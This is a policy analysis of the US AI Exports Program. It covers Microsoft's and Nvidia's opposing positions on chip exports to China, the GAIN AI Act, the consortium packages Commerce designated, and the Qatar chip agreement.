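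Microsoft runs these chips itself and rents out the computing power, along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended this arrangement in its comments to the Commerce Department on the program. A cloud operator can check who its customers are and cut off those it should not serve, whereas a company that sells chips outright loses that control once the chips leave the country. Renting also brings in money every month, so Microsoft has a commercial reason to prefer the safer arrangement.

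Kenya shows the limits of the approach. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment there, including a geothermal-powered data center that could eventually grow to one gigawatt. Smith's January 2025 essay presented the partnership as part of Microsoft's answer to Chinese influence in poorer countries. IFP later described the data center as "reportedly stalled" and used it to argue that companies should match projects to real demand. The plan does look oversized, since Kenya's peak electricity demand is only a little over two gigawatts. A smaller cloud service would have made a less impressive announcement but might have reached Kenyan users sooner.

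### The GAIN AI Act and who gets chips first

In 2025, the two companies' disagreement reached Congress. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill in October. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the act and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it did too.

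Nvidia opposed the bill. The company said it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. Huang called the bill even more harmful to the United States than the Diffusion Rule.

A made-up example shows when Nvidia would be right. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, buyers in the United States and allied countries want 90, and Chinese buyers want 30. If Nvidia fills the Chinese orders first, the other buyers get 70 and are 20 short. If it fills the Chinese orders last, the other buyers get all 90 and the Chinese buyers get 10. The bill would move the shortage of 20 chips from one group to the other. If Nvidia can make 130 chips, it can fill every order with 10 left over, and the bill would change only the paperwork.

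So the dispute depends largely on whether chips are scarce, and the evidence from that time is mixed. Demand for Nvidia's newest chips was very strong. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in the autumn that power was a bigger constraint than chips, and that Microsoft could end up storing chips it had nowhere to plug in. If Microsoft cannot use another chip, a sale to China does not take one away from it. American cloud companies also mostly want the latest generation rather than the H200, and an H200 made for China displaces one of those newer chips only if the two compete for the same factory lines, packaging or memory.

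The bill failed when Congress left it out of the final defense bill in December 2025, the same month Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. The bill's failure was a win for Nvidia, but the company still had to accept a milder version of the rule in Commerce's January 2026 licensing policy. That policy asked exporters to certify that there were enough of the chips for American customers and that making more for China would not take factory capacity from them. The H200s now sitting in Hong Kong took up factory capacity, but they have so far done little for American customers or for American influence in China.

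Microsoft's support for the bill is consistent with Smith's theory, which is about winning customers in third countries, and with his statement to the Senate that keeping advanced AI technology from adversaries was crucial. It also benefits Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, because a rule that puts Chinese buyers last can only improve its place in the queue for chips. Nvidia, however, benefits when more buyers compete for its chips. Each company would probably have taken the same side without any theory of national advantage, though that doesn't prove bad faith.

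### Whether chip sales bring influence

Huang's argument depends on American chips bringing American influence. But a Chinese company can buy Nvidia chips, train its own model on them and offer it worldwide. IFP makes the same point about exports to other countries, where selling only hardware gives Chinese companies a chance to run their own software on it. A country could fill its data centers with Nvidia chips while its schools, hospitals and ministries use Chinese models.

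Nvidia replies that this outcome would still be good for the United States. On the May 2025 earnings call, Huang said that America wins when models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen run best on American infrastructure. Anyone, in any country, who downloads a model tuned for Nvidia chips has a reason to buy them. If Chinese developers tuned their models for Huawei first, people who downloaded those models would have a reason to buy Huawei's chips instead. According to 凤凰网, Huang has called the prospect of DeepSeek launching first on Huawei a danger sign for the American technology industry.

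This answer suits a chip company but not OpenAI, which sells models and gains nothing when a foreign ministry chooses DeepSeek, whatever chips it runs on. Microsoft is somewhere in between, because it can make money from a Chinese model as long as the customer runs it in a Microsoft data center. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China* reported that Smith told the Senate Microsoft did not let its own employees use DeepSeek because of Chinese propaganda and the flow of personal data to China. Yet his written testimony listed DeepSeek among the models on which companies build AI services, and Microsoft offers DeepSeek's models to its cloud customers.

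DeepSeek has already moved partway toward the outcome Huang fears. It trained its early models on Nvidia chips, but since version 4 it has supported Huawei's chips alongside Nvidia's, 凤凰网 reported. That is less serious than a launch on Huawei alone, because developers can still choose Nvidia, but it makes leaving Nvidia easier. Selling more H200s to China would not necessarily reverse this shift, since a Chinese developer that has lost its supply once has good reason to keep a second supplier ready.

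## The consortia the firms proposed, and what government backing adds

When Commerce asked industry in October 2025 how to design the program, companies mostly asked for a version that suited what they already sold. OpenAI wanted help repeating the kind of partnership it already offered governments, and Microsoft wanted the US government to reassure the company's foreign customers. No comment from Nvidia or Oracle has surfaced, though either may have filed one of the 238 that Commerce received.

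### What the firms asked for

Benjamin Schwartz, OpenAI's head of infrastructure partnerships and policy, wrote the company's submission. According to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025), Schwartz argued that the world is settling on two AI stacks, one Chinese and one American, and that every country will end up using one of them. That division seems too simple, since many people already run Chinese models on Nvidia chips.

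Schwartz recommended "US-anchored consortia around the world". Foreign partners would get a stake in the American stack, and American companies in the success of foreign "national champions", the leading domestic firms that governments favor. OpenAI suggested that the Advocacy Center, the Commerce office that lobbies foreign governments for American bidders, oversee the arrangement. OpenAI also wanted partner countries to align their copyright rules for AI with one another.

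OpenAI's "AI Infrastructure Package" would combine computing power under a country's control with OpenAI's models and the tools to manage them, according to *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports*, an essay comparing how companies used the word "sovereign" in their filings. OpenAI could repeat the package from one country to the next. This is close to what OpenAI for Countries already offered.

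Many of Microsoft's customers worry as much about losing access to its technology, or about American officials reading their data, as about how well the technology works. The company therefore asked for "clear U.S. commitments not to invoke any 'kill switch' against trusted partners". It also wanted Washington to sign more agreements under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Those agreements set terms for how each country can request data from the other's companies.

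Two competitors' filings give some idea of what Nvidia and Oracle might have wanted, though they can't replace statements from the firms themselves. Each competitor recommended the arrangement under which it would sell the most. AMD, which sells chips, argued that the program should allow foreign buyers to own their AI systems outright, while Amazon's cloud division argued that American cloud providers should lead the consortia.

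Commerce's April 2026 call for proposals gave OpenAI more of what it wanted than it gave Microsoft:

| Request | Made by | Result in the April 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Consortia led by American companies | OpenAI | Met: the anchor member must be American |
| A stake for foreign partners | OpenAI | Partly met: foreign companies can join, but the benefits include no exchange of stakes |
| Common copyright rules | OpenAI | Not among the benefits |
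| A promise not to cut off trusted partners | Microsoft | Not among the benefits |
| More CLOUD Act agreements | Microsoft | Not among the benefits |
| Cloud providers as leaders | Amazon | Allowed but not required |

The call was unlikely to satisfy Microsoft, because the Commerce office that promotes exports cannot bind a future president or negotiate a data agreement by itself. A promise never to cut off a partner would also conflict with one of the security arguments for American-run cloud services. IFP recommends those services partly because the provider can "revoke access if necessary", which a foreign ministry would see as the kill switch.

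The known requests from OpenAI and Microsoft focus less on loans and licences. Amazon did address financing, asking Congress to change the charter of the International Development Finance Corporation so it could support sovereign projects. The call offers priority licence review, but only referrals to such agencies for financing.

### The 33 packages

Commerce designated 33 packages on November 16, or 42 percent of the 78 applications. These were only the first selections, so the other 45 applications have not necessarily failed. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so the published list has 19 different anchor members, according to the news agency IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

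AMD accounts for most of the difference. It reportedly leads 11 packages, a third of the total, which leaves 22 for the other 18 anchor members. Nvidia has far more of the AI chip market than AMD but reportedly leads just one package, which includes more than 50 companies. The number of packages a company leads is therefore a poor guide to how much it can sell.

Nvidia and AMD have made opposite choices about who assembles the packages. Nvidia depends on others for most of the finished applications that a hospital or tax office would use, and a very large consortium lets it offer many combinations under one designation. But the buyer still has to choose among them and find out who is responsible when something breaks, a problem IFP raised with consortia in general. AMD divides its offer into separate packages, which could make each one easier to understand but leaves American officials with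 11 AMD offers to explain.

Microsoft leads one package and takes part in another led by Armada, an American company that builds portable data centers. Microsoft's own package suits a government that wants a large cloud provider to handle everything. Armada's equipment could suit a mine, a port or a small country that doesn't need a huge data center. After the stalled project in Kenya, Microsoft has reason to want a smaller product.

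Oracle's position is unclear because there is no good evidence that it leads or has joined any of the 33 packages. Even without joining, it could rent computing power to another company's consortium, as long as it was not the largest supplier in the hardware layer. Oracle could also apply for individual deals in the on-demand round, which suits a company bidding for specific government contracts, such as the one in Japan.

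### How OpenAI can be a consortium by itself

OpenAI is the only member of its consortium, although it makes few of the physical things that AI needs. Its package consists of services it hosts, which makes the five layers much easier to cover. If a foreign education ministry buys ChatGPT for its schools, OpenAI owns the application and the model, and it can also provide tools for handling the ministry's data and controls that protect the service. The remaining layer, hardware, is the data center where the service runs, which OpenAI can rent from a cloud company.

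The ministry gets all five layers but signs one contract. OpenAI pays a cloud provider for the use of its servers, and the ministry never deals with that provider. This is presumably why Commerce accepted OpenAI as the main supplier of the hardware layer, since Commerce's rules would otherwise have required the cloud provider to join. If so, a package can count as "full-stack" when the customer receives every layer, even if the supplier doesn't own them all.

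This reading gives IFP much of what it recommended in December 2025. IFP had asked Commerce to count American-run cloud services as exports, whether or not the data center was in the buyer's country. It had also asked Commerce to drop the consortium requirement for American companies working without foreign partners, because many large ones could offer the full stack alone. Commerce kept the requirement but let a consortium have one member, which has nearly the same effect.

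The buyer of a hosted service does not have to guess how many chips it will need in five years, but it gets no computing capacity of its own, as with OpenAI's other service-only deals. Such a deal may involve no new chips or buildings, so OpenAI has less use for the program's help with licences and financing.

Salesforce proposed a different kind of package. Stan reported that it is built around the company's business software and runs on its own cloud platform, with data tools from Informatica and a mix of Salesforce's and other companies' models. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A designation can help such a company find customers in more countries, but Salesforce didn't need one to start exporting.

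### Would the deals happen anyway?

The analysts Winter-Levy and Tawil made this objection before the first applications closed. In Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they warned that the program could claim credit for deals that American companies would have made without it. They wanted Commerce to ask whether federal support changes the outcome, a test known as additionality. Their example was the first project marketed under the program, an AI data center in South Korea, a close ally with an advanced technology industry and plenty of American suppliers already.

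The four firms' records support the objection. Microsoft committed billions of dollars to the UAE, OpenAI and Oracle joined Stargate UAE, and Nvidia sold chips across the world before Commerce had designated any package. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) pointed out that Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were already closing full-stack deals abroad on their own. The think tank worried that the program might become a gatekeeper, making companies without a designation look second-rate to foreign buyers.

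Winter-Levy and Tawil were a little hard on the call, though, when they said it failed to address additionality directly and gave companies scant guidance on which markets mattered. It did include a loose version of the test they wanted. According to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, each proposal had to name a target country or region and the foreign competition there. The case for designation would generally be stronger where demand was clear and American involvement could sway a choice between American technology and that of a country such as China.

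Commerce could not apply the test to any particular sale. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Technology Export Proposals Being Accepted*, a standing consortium did not have to identify a buyer or a specific opportunity. Officials can still judge whether a deal would have closed anyway when a designated company later asks for help with a bid, or in the on-demand round.

There is also some disagreement about what the program is for. When Commerce announced the call in March 2026, Under Secretary William Kimmitt said in its release that American leadership depended on exporting AI "to allies around the world". A data center in South Korea fits that aim. Winter-Levy and Tawil would focus on large countries that could still choose Chinese technology, and IFP suggests Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. By their standard, officials who work on another sale to a close ally are mostly wasting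 their time.

Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that choosing harder markets is risky because the deals that most need government help often have the weakest business case. To address this, IFP proposes looking for evidence of lasting demand at the proposed size and allowing smaller packages where a full data center would sit idle. It would measure success by how soon a project starts running, how much of its capacity customers use, whether they renew their contracts and how much private money federal financing attracts, rather than by the size of the announcement.

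Chinese companies are already selling to the customers IFP has in mind. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes "AI in a box" packages from Huawei and Alibaba, which are supposed to combine Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and pre-trained models. CNAS, a Washington think tank that supports the program, says these products suit buyers with less technical skill. Such buyers may not care who has the best chip if only one supplier offers a product that works on arrival. This is the best argument for full-stack packages, and it favors the smaller ones.

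Government backing can also lose a company business. France put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, which led to years of argument over whether American officials could access the data. France eventually moved to a domestic supplier. Winter-Levy and Tawil point out that this happened without any federal branding on Microsoft's offer. An official American label might make a similar sale harder, and the program gives Microsoft no new legal promise to answer critics with.

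### What lobbying, loans and licences could change

Commerce bases its case for lobbying on the value of the deals American companies have won with its help. In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited the Advocacy Center with helping them win more than $383 billion in deals since Trump returned to office, compared with $73.4 billion over the same period of the Biden administration.

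The total covers every industry, and Commerce published it before designating any AI packages, so none of it can be a result of designation. It also does not separate deals won through officials' lobbying from deals the companies would have won without it. For example, an airline that orders $10 billion of American aircraft after an ambassador calls might have ordered them anyway. The US Trade and Development Agency, which pays for early project studies, reported $231 in American exports for every dollar it spent in fiscal 2024. IFP cites this audited figure, but the same doubt applies to it.

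Still, some help can come only from a government, such as pressure on another government to change a data rule or an assurance to a foreign bank that a project has Washington's support. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept that some buyers want such assurances. The promise against cut-offs that Microsoft requested could also come only from Washington. For the largest companies, Washington's most valuable contribution would probably be a commitment about its own behavior, which designation does not provide.

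Federal financing is small compared with what the largest cloud companies spend on AI. IFP puts the combined financing authority of the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation at about $305 billion over six years, for projects of every kind. It compares this with the $650 billion the cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. Spread evenly, the federal money comes to about $51 billion a year, less than a tenth of the companies' expected 2026 spending. The Export-Import Bank has signaled that it might use up to $100 billion for energy and critical minerals.

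Microsoft hardly needs a federal loan, but its customers might. A loan guarantee lowers a foreign buyer's borrowing cost, which could decide whether a poorer country can afford an Nvidia system. Insurance against war or expropriation could matter to investors in places like the Gulf, where Iranian attacks damaged data centers in 2026, if the agency's rules allow it to cover them. Government backing may also be more useful to OpenAI than to Microsoft, because OpenAI has cut its infrastructure plans and relies on partners' money abroad.

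Faster licensing would help Nvidia most, because its local customers in Southeast Asia and Brazil lack the exemption that Microsoft and Oracle have under the November rule. If one of those customers buys Nvidia chips through a designated package, priority review could bring them months sooner, but it could also make little difference because Commerce has not committed to a deadline.

As of early December 2026, no company or agency appears to have attributed a contract, loan or licence to designation under the program. This is weak evidence against the program, because the first designations are less than three weeks old and governments rarely buy that fast. The South Korean data center comes closest to a result, but its promoters linked it to the program before Commerce had chosen any packages.

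### The Qatar agreement

One week after the designations, Commerce announced a chip deal that did not depend on them. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes an agreement under which the United States will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. Commerce valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars.

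The announcement does not mention the program. It presents the agreement as a successor to the economic partnership that Trump made with Qatar in May 2025, and it sets security conditions on who can enter the data centers, who can use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers. The two governments agreed on the number of chips and how to divide them between Qatari and American operators before any supplier was named. If each chip is at least as powerful as an H100, the total is six times the national cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set.

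So at least some of the largest deals still go through direct negotiation, as the UAE's did. A designated package offers a foreign buyer a product, but Qatar also needed permission to import very large numbers of chips, and only the American government could grant that. Priority review of individual licences adds less when the total has been agreed in advance.

Designation could still help a company compete for part of the Qatari business. Commerce named neither the chip supplier nor the American operators, so Nvidia could sell the hardware and Microsoft or Oracle could run some of it. But a smaller anchor member would probably benefit more from Commerce's introductions than these three companies would.

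IFP says the UAE agreements took a year of intensive high-level work and that the government has too few people to repeat that in dozens of countries. It therefore advised Commerce to save the program's resources for places where American companies are weak or face strong Chinese competition, and to avoid subsidizing the Gulf. On that view, the program didn't fail by playing no part in the Qatar deal, and a sale in Egypt or Indonesia that a Chinese supplier had been about to win would be a much better test of it.
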